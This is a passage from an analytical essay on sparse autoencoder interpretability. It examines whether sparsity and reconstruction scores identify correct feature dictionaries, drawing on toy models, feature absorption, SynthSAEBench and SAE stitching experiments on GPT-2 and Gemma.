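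The other remedy is to charge for width. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace L0 with an estimate of description length, as Dennett's test would suggest:

$$\text{bits per activation} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits needed for one latent's strength and $m$ is the width. At $B = 7$, a published GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and a width of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A lookup table with a latent for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1 but needs about 2,006 bits, of which 1,999 identify the latent. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which doesn't follow from their formula, but the lookup table needs more bits than the SAE on either figure.) The comparison somewhat favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other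 two methods lose nothing.

Penalizing width can change which SAE ranks best, as Ayonrinde and colleagues showed with images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error, so the sparsest one dominated all the others on L0 and error alone. It was also very wide, and its latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The narrowest SAEs had latents for small fragments of digits. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

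The penalty for width is small, though, because doubling the width adds only one bit per active latent. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents at an L0 of 32 therefore adds 128 bits per activation. A comparison could also penalize storage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with ones whose directions are mostly zeros and so take less space at the same width.

### Training budget

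Wider SAEs also need more training. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so an SAE four times as wide would need about 2.3 times as much text. The study by He and colleagues lists the same 5 billion tokens for both of its widths. On attention outputs, its wider SAEs preserved the network's performance less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. The researchers suggest that the wider dictionaries break stable features into less consistent pieces. Another possible explanation is that the wider SAEs were trained on too little text, which would make their worse results partly an effect of the token budget.

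No two designs in these comparisons switch rank just because both trained for longer, so that kind of reversal remains only a logical possibility. *Aligned Training* found that its advantage in reconstruction persisted when training grew from 50 million to 500 million tokens. The ranking in the Switch experiments does reverse, depending on whether researchers match computation or width.

### Squared error or prediction loss

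An SAE normally learns to rebuild activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs so that the network would make the same predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. A second version also had to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. They compared both with an ordinary SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

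| SAE | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Increase in prediction loss | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | about 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | about 0.145 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | about 0.125 | 0.56 |

The SAE in the last row dominates the ordinary one on L0 and prediction loss, but not on L0 and squared error, because the ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations much more accurately. The ordinary SAE doesn't dominate the other one under squared error either, but it is no longer dominated, so the exclusion claim applies to it only when error is measured by prediction loss.

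The two measures diverge because some reconstruction errors have little or no effect on the network's output. The network rescales activations before using them, so a reconstruction whose norm is much too small can still lead to the right predictions. Braun and colleagues also found a direction in layer 10 along which the activation's exact value hardly affects the output, except at the first position in a text. The ordinary SAE still reproduces that value accurately, and has a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from the direction. The SAE trained to match later layers has 2 latents in the same region.

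Prediction loss is also an imperfect measure, because an SAE could reach the correct predictions by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues added the second version for this reason. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that briefly retraining an SAE on predictions alone gave virtually the same prediction loss as retraining it on predictions and squared error together, but a clearly worse squared error, so only squared error distinguishes the two SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends reporting reconstruction and downstream loss separately.

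### Other measures of simplicity

In the same table, the choice of sparsity measure also changes whether one of the two end-to-end SAEs dominates the other. Neither dominates on L0 and prediction loss, because the SAE that matches later layers has the lower loss but the other is sparser. If L0 is replaced with the number of latents that ever fire, the SAE that matches later layers dominates, since it has fewer of these (15,000 against 22,000) as well as a lower loss. There is reason to care about L0 when reading a single activation, and about the number of latents that ever fire when labeling the whole dictionary.

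Some alternatives to L0 are less sensible than others because they depend on the lengths of the directions. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the sum of the strengths, which the L1 penalty uses, but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the length of every direction at one.

### AdaptiveK and its distant rivals

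Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, proposed an SAE that uses more latents for more complex text. A linear probe predicts a passage's complexity from the activation, and the SAE then keeps between 20 and 320 latents. On eight language models, they report dominance in the ordinary sense, with lower error than seven rival designs at the same L0.

The AdaptiveK paper also mentions that some rivals match or beat AdaptiveK's error with more than ten times as many active latents. It sets these rivals aside because an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct perfectly, and concludes that AdaptiveK "transcends" the traditional frontier.

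The dismissal is correct for the rivals that only match AdaptiveK's error, since they have a higher L0. The rivals with lower error also have a higher L0, which is the usual tradeoff, so AdaptiveK does not dominate them and dismissing them departs from the dominance criterion. The appeal to infinite width doesn't justify dismissing them either, because it concerns dictionaries that keep L0 low by having enormous numbers of latents, whereas every SAE in this comparison has 16,384 latents and these rivals have a high L0.

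Yao and colleagues could have made a better argument. As Gao and colleagues point out, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation. The smallest model in the comparison, Pythia-70M, has activations with 512 entries, and the settings for the TopK rivals go up to 640 latents. It is hard to call an SAE sparse when it uses more latents than the activation has entries. A limit on L0 could reasonably exclude such an SAE, provided that the experimenters state the limit and apply it to every design. *ClasSAE* is more careful with a similar case. One of its SAEs, whose L0 was not set in advance, reached an L0 of 1,184 and explained 99.1% of the variance, more than any of the others. *ClasSAE* excludes it from the matched comparison but doesn't describe it as beaten.

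Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK and the competing methods on an equal budget of 250,000 activations, or about 15 per latent. That budget is tiny by current standards, so the ranking might be different after normal training.

### Relative verdicts can still be objective

Dominance depends on the comparison, but it is not a matter of opinion. Water's boiling point similarly depends on pressure, but is determined once the pressure is fixed. Switch SAEs beat TopK at equal computation and lose at equal width, and anyone who repeats both experiments carefully should find both results.

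The exclusion claim therefore has to specify the network, the layer and the text, the rival dictionaries and their encoders, the dictionary width or any penalty on width, the training budget, the measures of error and simplicity, and any limit on L0. Once these are fixed, a dominated dictionary is worse than some rival on the chosen scores.

Dismissing a dictionary because it is dominated under one set of conditions requires a reason to think those conditions suit the purpose at hand. Such reasons often exist. Hardly anyone would defend unlimited width, and a team with limited computing power has good reason to compare dictionaries at equal compute. Where several sets of conditions are reasonable, dismissal is safest if the dictionary loses under all of them. Standard ReLU SAEs come fairly close to this, since Gao and colleagues found that they did worse than TopK SAEs of equal width on both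 squared error and prediction loss. Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE does not, because it is dominated on prediction loss but not on squared error.

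## Can an undominated dictionary be wrong, and a correct one dominated?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they cannot check directly whether the frontier picks out the right dictionaries. They can check this on synthetic data, where they choose the feature directions themselves, add them together in different combinations to make activations, and train an SAE on the result. The chosen directions form the ground-truth dictionary, which a sound criterion should count as legitimate.

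### An example with two features

Suppose two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each have strength 1 whenever they are present. Each occurs alone a quarter of the time, and they occur together the other half. As before, latent strengths cannot be negative. Suppose also that the offset is zero and that the encoder always finds the best strengths.

The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. It uses one latent for either feature alone and two for the pair, and it makes no errors:

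$$L_0 = \tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 1.5, \qquad E = 0$$

If only one latent can be active per input, the correct dictionary still reconstructs each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but it has to leave one out when both are present. This produces a squared error of 1 on half the inputs, so the average error is 0.5.

Other directions do better under the same limit. If $v_1$ is at 0 degrees and $v_2$ is at 90, their sum is at 45 degrees and has length $\sqrt2$. A single latent can reproduce only the part of an input along its direction. For an input of length $r$ at angle $\varphi$ and a latent at angle $\theta$, the squared length of the remainder is $r^2\sin^2(\varphi-\theta)$.

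Two latents have to cover three kinds of input, so one of them must cover two kinds. Suppose one latent stays on $v_2$ and the other, at angle $\theta$, covers both $v_1$ alone and the pair. The average error is then

$$E(\theta) = \tfrac14\sin^2\theta + \tfrac12\cdot 2\sin^2(45^\circ-\theta) = \tfrac58 - \tfrac18\cos 2\theta - \tfrac12\sin 2\theta$$

This is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = 4$, which gives $\theta \approx 38^\circ$ and

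$$E = \frac{5-\sqrt{17}}{8} \approx 0.11$$

The latent is tilted 38 degrees from $v_1$ towards $v_2$. Pointing it straight at the pair would give an error of 0.125. The remaining option, using one latent for the pair and the other for both single features, gives an error of at least 0.25, because moving a direction closer to $v_1$ moves it away from $v_2$.

With a third latent that points along $v_1+v_2$ and fires only for the pair, every input needs exactly one latent and the error is zero.

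| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correct, one active latent allowed | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tilted | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Correct plus a latent for the pair | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At a width of two, the tilted dictionary is on the frontier because no two-latent dictionary with an L0 of 1 or less has a smaller error. Only its mirror image, which keeps $v_1$ and tilts the other latent, has an equal error. The tilted latent matches neither feature, nor the pair. When $v_1$ occurs alone, the reconstruction contains 0.62 of $v_1$ and also 0.49 of $v_2$, which is absent from the input. The mirror image has the same L0, and its reconstruction wrongly includes $v_1$ when $v_2$ occurs alone. According to the plurality claim, both dictionaries are genuine perspectives.

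The correct dictionary with no limit on active latents is also on the two-latent frontier, since no other pair of directions achieves zero error with an L0 as low as 1.5. It is no longer on the frontier once a third latent is available, because the three-latent dictionary dominates every other row of the table. Only dictionaries that leave some inputs with no active latent can avoid being dominated by it.

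The assumption of a zero offset matters here. Each feature is present three quarters of the time, so an SAE could use $v_1+v_2$ as its offset and represent each feature's absence with one latent. That would give an L0 of 0.5 and no error. Most features in a language model are absent from most inputs, so this approach would help little there.

The argument that sparsity favors latents for common combinations of features is almost as old as SAE research on language models. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considered an SAE with three latents and data with three features, two common and one rare. The SAE may use its third latent for the common pair and omit the rare feature if the gain in sparsity outweighs the rare feature's contribution to the error. A comment under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that SAEs with more latents than there are features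 also learn combinations, such as "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle". Other surplus latents become duplicates or stop firing.

The result also depends on the fixed strengths. If the two strengths vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the pair no longer always lies along $v_1+v_2$, and its single latent can't represent the difference between the strengths. This adds an average error of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ when both features are present, or about 0.011 over all inputs. The three-latent dictionary is still sparser than the correct one (1 against 1.5), but it no longer has zero error, so neither dominates the other. Many people would still choose the sparser one based on those scores.

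### Fifty features and too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same kind of mixing in trained SAEs. Their main experiment has 50 perpendicular features in a space of 100 dimensions. Random correlations make some features likely to occur together and others unlikely to. On average 11 features are present at once, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0.

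Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, and varied the number allowed to fire. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. They then limited the ground-truth dictionary to an L0 of 5 as well. Although its directions were wrong, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the ground-truth dictionary's 4.88.

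Two theorems in an appendix explain why. Theorem F.1 covers two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time, as in the example above. According to the theorem, if the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features. The error formula in its proof also gives an error of 0.11 for the tilted dictionary.

Theorem F.2 covers any number of features and shows that the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose that latent $i$ sometimes fires while feature $j$ is present but excluded by the limit on active latents. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds a little of the missing feature to the reconstruction on those inputs, so the error there falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A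 small enough tilt therefore reduces the overall error, and gradient descent will move away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there. In a smaller experiment with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at the correct dictionary, with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2, and the latents still became mixed.

The theorems don't describe these trained SAEs exactly, because they assume that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and that there are no offsets. Under those assumptions, mixing helps if two features ever occur together, and the tilt is always towards the missing feature. In the five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and latents picked up a negative component of features that tended not to occur with their own. The offsets in a trained SAE probably explain the difference, since they can account for how often each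 feature is present on average, so that mixing helps only when features are correlated.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the negative components would look odd in a language model. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative "Harry Potter" component only because the two topics rarely occur together.

### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high also damages the dictionary. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE with an L0 of 18 had some mixed latents, although many others were still correct. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests a reason, based on a similar experiment with 20 features. When an SAE can use more latents than there are features present, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly in several ways, and the training loss doesn't favour the correct one.

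This error is easier to undo than the mixing caused by a low L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they started an SAE of the same width at an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

The frontier criterion works well when L0 is too high and has problems only when L0 is too low. The ground-truth dictionary has no error with 11 active latents, so it dominates any SAE that uses 18, and the exclusion claim correctly rules out the SAE with the degenerate latents.

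### Looking for the right L0

In a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions in the dictionary. Each pair scores between 0 (perpendicular) and 1 (parallel). If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, they become more similar and the average rises. In the 50-feature experiment the average was lowest at an L0 of 11, as they had hoped.

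Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then applied the measure to Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. They also tested how well a simple classifier could detect a known concept from a few of the same SAEs' latents. At layer 5, the similarity rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200, and the classifier performs best at about the same L0. The results at layer 12 are similar, and they estimate that the correct L0 there is around 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100.

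The match with probing is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that 200 is the number of features present in Gemma's activations. At layer 5 the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum is somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that at layer 12 an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single L0 would be right for the whole dictionary.

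The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even then the latents weren't entirely clean, because a dictionary that is too narrow also reduces its error by mixing in features that have no latent of their own.

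### Which claim fails, and under what conditions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that sparsity–reconstruction plots would lead researchers to throw away a perfect SAE. Their own plot supports a narrower conclusion, because nothing in the experiment dominates the ground-truth dictionary at its own sparsity, an L0 of 11. The trained SAEs have lower error than the ground-truth dictionary only when both have an L0 below 11. At 11, the trained SAE matches it exactly, according to *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post about the same experiment.

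The ground-truth dictionary would remain undominated whichever finite SAEs were trained. Feature strengths in this experiment vary continuously, so inputs with ten features present spread out in ten dimensions, and any nine directions can reach only a vanishingly small share of them. A finite dictionary of any size therefore cannot reconstruct every input exactly with fewer latents than there are features present. The ground-truth dictionary achieves zero error at the lowest L0 that allows it, so only something like the infinitely wide lookup table could dominate it.

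The plurality claim fails first, because the SAE with an L0 of 5 is on the frontier even though none of its latents is right. It is the best of the SAEs compared at that sparsity, and the ground-truth dictionary doesn't dominate it because that dictionary uses more than twice as many active latents.

The exclusion claim fails under narrower conditions, such as when every dictionary in a comparison is held to an L0 below the true one. At an L0 of 5, the correct directions reconstruct worse than mixed ones, so rejecting the dominated dictionary means rejecting the correct one. This could easily happen in practice. If 200 is even roughly right for Gemma-2-2B, then any comparison among SAEs with L0s below 100 falls entirely in the range where mixed directions reconstruct better.

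The other condition is that there is no penalty for extra latents, which is how the three-latent dictionary dominates the correct one in the two-feature example. When feature strengths vary, the correct dictionary can't be dominated this way, but only because its reconstruction error is exactly zero. With overlapping features and a simple encoder, the correct dictionary would have some error, and a wider dictionary with latents for common combinations of features could then beat it on both sparsity and reconstruction.

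### How sparsity rewards absorption

The correct dictionary can also be dominated at equal width and with no limit on L0, if its features form a hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this happens through feature absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so a correct dictionary with a latent for each feature has to fire both the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent on that word. But an SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and stop firing the general latent there. It then gets an equally good reconstruction with one latent instead of two.

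They produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and feature 1 was present 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they changed one thing, making feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present. The SAE now learned one latent that pointed along feature 0 but fired only when feature 1 was absent, and another that pointed along the sum of the two. It still learned the other two features correctly.

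Features 2 and 3 are each present 5% of the time, so the correct dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. With absorption, one fewer latent is active on the 5% of inputs that contain both feature 0 and feature 1, which lowers the L0 to 0.35. Both dictionaries have four latents and zero error, so the absorbed dictionary dominates the correct one, and the correct one counts as worse under the exclusion claim.

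Chanin and colleagues also proved that training pushes in this direction. Let $p$ be the probability that the general feature occurs without the specific one, and $q$ the probability that they occur together. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the general feature's direction the specific latent has taken over. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, while the two latents' contribution to the L1 penalty is

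$$p + q(2-\delta)$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent favours more absorption at every step. L0 falls only when absorption is complete, because the general latent keeps firing, more and more weakly, until then. The formula lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it takes over more of the general one. If every direction has a length of one instead, the penalty when both features are present still falls, but from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1.

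Absorption is less complete when feature strengths vary, because a latent that combines two features scales both together and can't reproduce every ratio between them. In another version of the toy model, the general feature's strength varied, and its latent sometimes fired weakly as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the combined latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. The SAE uses one fewer latent only on some inputs and reconstructs with a small error, so it no longer strictly dominates the correct dictionary. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* varies the strengths in its own experiment for this reason, since absorption would have been a distraction there.

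The "short" example comes from a real SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One of its latents fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The second latent's direction overlaps only slightly with "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. To test whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues removed the second latent while the model was answering a question about the word's first letter, and the model's preference for the right letter dropped sharply. Removing only the part of the latent's direction without the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

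Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, hundreds in all, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones. Someone who had seen the general latent fire on dozens of words starting with S would have no reason to suspect that it fails to fire on others.

### Better reconstruction, worse recovery

The designers of these small examples chose the features to make a point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to test whether reconstruction and recovery also diverge in a larger, more realistic setting. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent and never with its siblings. Weaker correlations link the rest. On average, 34 features are present at once.

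The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to find. For five SAE designs, *SynthSAEBench* varies L0 from 15 to 45 and trains five SAEs at each setting. It measures recovery in two ways. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages how closely the directions in each pair agree. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature it resembles most and computes an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present and falls with false alarms and misses.

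The Matching Pursuit SAE has the best reconstruction. It selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. But it recovers features poorly on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but recover features best, with a top F1 of about 0.88. At the same width and L0, the Matching Pursuit SAE therefore dominates the Matryoshka SAE, and the exclusion claim rules out the dictionary that is closer to the truth.

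Matching Pursuit seems to do this by exploiting the overlap between features. When *SynthSAEBench* packs the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlap more, the other designs reconstruct less of the activation, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct more of it and recover the features less well. Their more flexible encoder can find combinations of latents that add up to the right activation without representing the features in it. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder.

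Matching Pursuit's stronger encoder arguably makes this comparison unfair, but the criterion also fails when the encoders are the same. Matryoshka SAEs differ from ordinary BatchTopK SAEs only in training, yet they reconstruct less well and recover features better.

However, an SAE can do badly at both reconstruction and recovery, as ordinary ReLU SAEs did in a version with deeper hierarchies. The ranking by recovery can also change. When the strength of each feature varied a lot, ReLU SAEs had the best agreement in direction, though *SynthSAEBench* doesn't explain why. Changes to the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy left the main pattern intact.

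The features were also detectable, since classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common ones, well above the best SAE. The three works with the most detailed results here share an author, David Chanin, so independent evidence is useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a separate synthetic test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks themselves, using the data from *SynthSAEBench* and a perfect SAE built from the true directions.

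### Does "correct" assume a single list of features?

A perspectival realist can object that these results count against the frontier only if one list of features is the right one. The experimenter generated the data from a particular list, but the SAE is trained only on the activations, and other lists might describe them equally well.

The two-feature example partly supports this. Its activations take only three values: $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1+v_2$. Three features that never occur together, one of them pointing along $v_1+v_2$, could have produced exactly the same data, and the three-latent dictionary would then be the ground truth. We can't tell from the activations which set of features produced them, so it is hard to see why the original designer's intentions should settle which dictionary is correct.

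Researchers have had this disagreement about a real experiment. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that SAEs learned combinations of the features its authors had built in, instead of the individual features. A critic showed mathematically that the natural directions in one of the datasets weren't the intended ones, and the authors conceded the point. Another reader thought the result "seems like a success of the SAE". Anders answered that calling it a failure had assumed an SAE's job is to recover the known features.

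But the objection doesn't justify the tilted dictionary. Features along its two directions, used one at a time, could not have produced the data, because the dictionary gets two of the three kinds of input wrong. It is inaccurate whichever list of features one accepts, and so is the SAE that used 5 latents where 11 features were present. A perspectival realist can accept the latent for the pair as another perspective, which answers the example in which the correct dictionary is dominated but not the examples in which wrong dictionaries are undominated.

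Even the choice between the pair and its parts is often easier to settle than in the two-feature example. If the two features' strengths vary independently, inputs with both features spread out in two dimensions, which is evidence for two features rather than one. Evidence may also come from outside the activations. Till's definition requires a true feature to play a causal role, so that switching it on or off changes the network's output in a way that makes sense. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* sets a stricter requirement, that a feature be a property of the network's weights and recognisable without the full dataset.

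Tests of this kind don't require a complete list of features. In the "short" experiment, Chanin and colleagues needed to know only that the model uses information about first letters, which they could check by intervening on that information. The general latent missed a case that the model handled correctly, which is a fault if the latent is supposed to stand for "starts with S", whatever else is in the dictionary. A perspectival realist could still relabel it "starts with S, except in *short* and some other words", but this accurate label would make the latent much harder to interpret.

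### From toy models to real networks

A toy model can refute a general principle such as the plurality claim, because one clear counterexample is enough. The counterexamples are also fair, since SAEs are meant for exactly this kind of data. *SynthSAEBench* likewise describes itself as a lower-bound test, because a design that fails on data that meets its assumptions is unlikely to work on data that might not.

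It is much harder to say how often the same thing happens in a language model. The amount of mixing depends on how many features there are, how often they occur together and how much they overlap, and nobody knows these numbers for a real network. *SynthSAEBench* sets its overlap to roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and calls this a reasonable baseline. With less overlap, Matching Pursuit should get less of an advantage from it. The benchmark's hierarchies are also much simpler than those in language.

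Real features might not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found structures in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that seem to need several dimensions, such as concepts arranged in a circle. One latent per feature isn't the correct decomposition for a feature like that, and two dictionaries that divide the circle at different points could both be reasonable. The plurality claim might be more plausible for such features than it is in toy models made of separate directions.

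There is some evidence that the toy results carry over to language models. Absorption appears in real SAEs in the first-letter experiments. *SynthSAEBench* notes that Matryoshka SAEs on language models also do well on other tests despite poor reconstruction, and that Matching Pursuit SAEs show the reverse pattern. This evidence doesn't identify a language model's true features, but it makes it unlikely that the gap between reconstruction and recovery is limited to synthetic data.

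## Do undominated dictionaries offer different views of the network?

Toy models can show that an undominated dictionary is wrong. They are less useful for judging whether undominated dictionaries are alternatives to one another, because that depends on how dictionaries for real networks differ. Two dictionaries might contain different information about the network, or the same information at a coarser or finer grain. They might also differ only because training used different random seeds, in which case they would hardly count as two perspectives.

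### How one latent becomes several

The best-known difference is how finely dictionaries divide features. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent of a narrower dictionary with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider dictionary had three latents for the same text: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded plain text.

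Splitting a latent can lower the combined error and sparsity penalty whether or not the network represents the same distinctions, so the three latents are not necessarily a more detailed view of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary.

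Even perfect training would tend to split general latents, so splitting isn't a sign that training failed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that latents must meet at a local minimum of the loss. Roughly, latents are stable when switching one off leaves the others free to take the same range of values as before. Latents for a general concept and its special cases break this condition, because "dog" can't be on when "animal" is off.

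One check is to keep widening the dictionary and see whether the number of features levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this for small networks trained on a task with a bounded number of meaningful features. The count levelled off under a moderate sparsity penalty, but it kept growing across all the widths tested under a weak one.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish new information from reworked old information. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

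Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one without retraining either. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the most similar direction in the narrower SAE. The next step depends on the cosine similarity between the two:

- Below 0.7, they call the latent novel. Adding it usually lowers the narrower SAE's error, so the narrower SAE was missing that information.
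- Above 0.7, they call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it usually raises the error, because the stitched SAE now contributes much the same thing twice. They therefore swap it in, along with any related latents, and take out the latents that it resembles.

(For the Gemma SAEs the threshold is 0.4.)

The 1,536-latent SAE, for example, has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider SAE's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 have no close counterpart in the narrower SAE, and adding them to it reduces its error by almost 10%.

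Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. The additions raised L0 and the swaps lowered it on average. The wider SAEs therefore differ from the narrower ones both in what they represent and in how finely they divide it.

Whether all eight SAEs count as perspectives depends on how the comparison treats width:

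| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Status if width is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | undominated |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | undominated |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | dominated |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | dominated |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | dominated |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | dominated |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | undominated |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | undominated |

If width is a third score to keep low, all eight SAEs are undominated, because every increase in width lowers the error. If width is ignored, the 49,152-latent SAE dominates the four just above it in the table. The choice of rule changes which SAEs are undominated, but not the latents in each SAE.

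L0 hardly varies in this experiment, so the results are only indirect evidence about dictionaries like A and C in the invented example, which have the same width but different sparsity. A direct test would stitch together SAEs of the same width trained at different sparsity settings.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in a narrower one. Leask and colleagues suspected that sparsity was the cause, as in the two-feature example. Using one latent for "blue square" is sparser than using separate latents for "blue" and "square", although the combined latent contains nothing new.

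To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE, in this case the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE represents each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It breaks up a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. It breaks up a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

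The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of the ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. This is awkward for the exclusion claim, because the 49,152-latent SAE dominates the 3,072-latent one on the scores in the table, yet the smaller SAE's directions help to explain what the larger SAE's latents are made of.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part of the "Einstein" direction may well be specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE also has its own width and sparsity setting, and its training also favors learning combinations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the latents of wide SAEs are not atomic than that the meta-latents are.

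Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary widths and choose one that suits the task, though they acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right one. When they tested how well a single latent could detect a known concept, the best width differed between datasets. Their results support the plurality claim fairly well for width, since a narrow and a wide dictionary can be useful for different purposes and the wide one contains information that the narrow one lacks.

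### Same data, different seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed shouldn't change anything about the network under study. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, so the seed made little difference for those SAEs.

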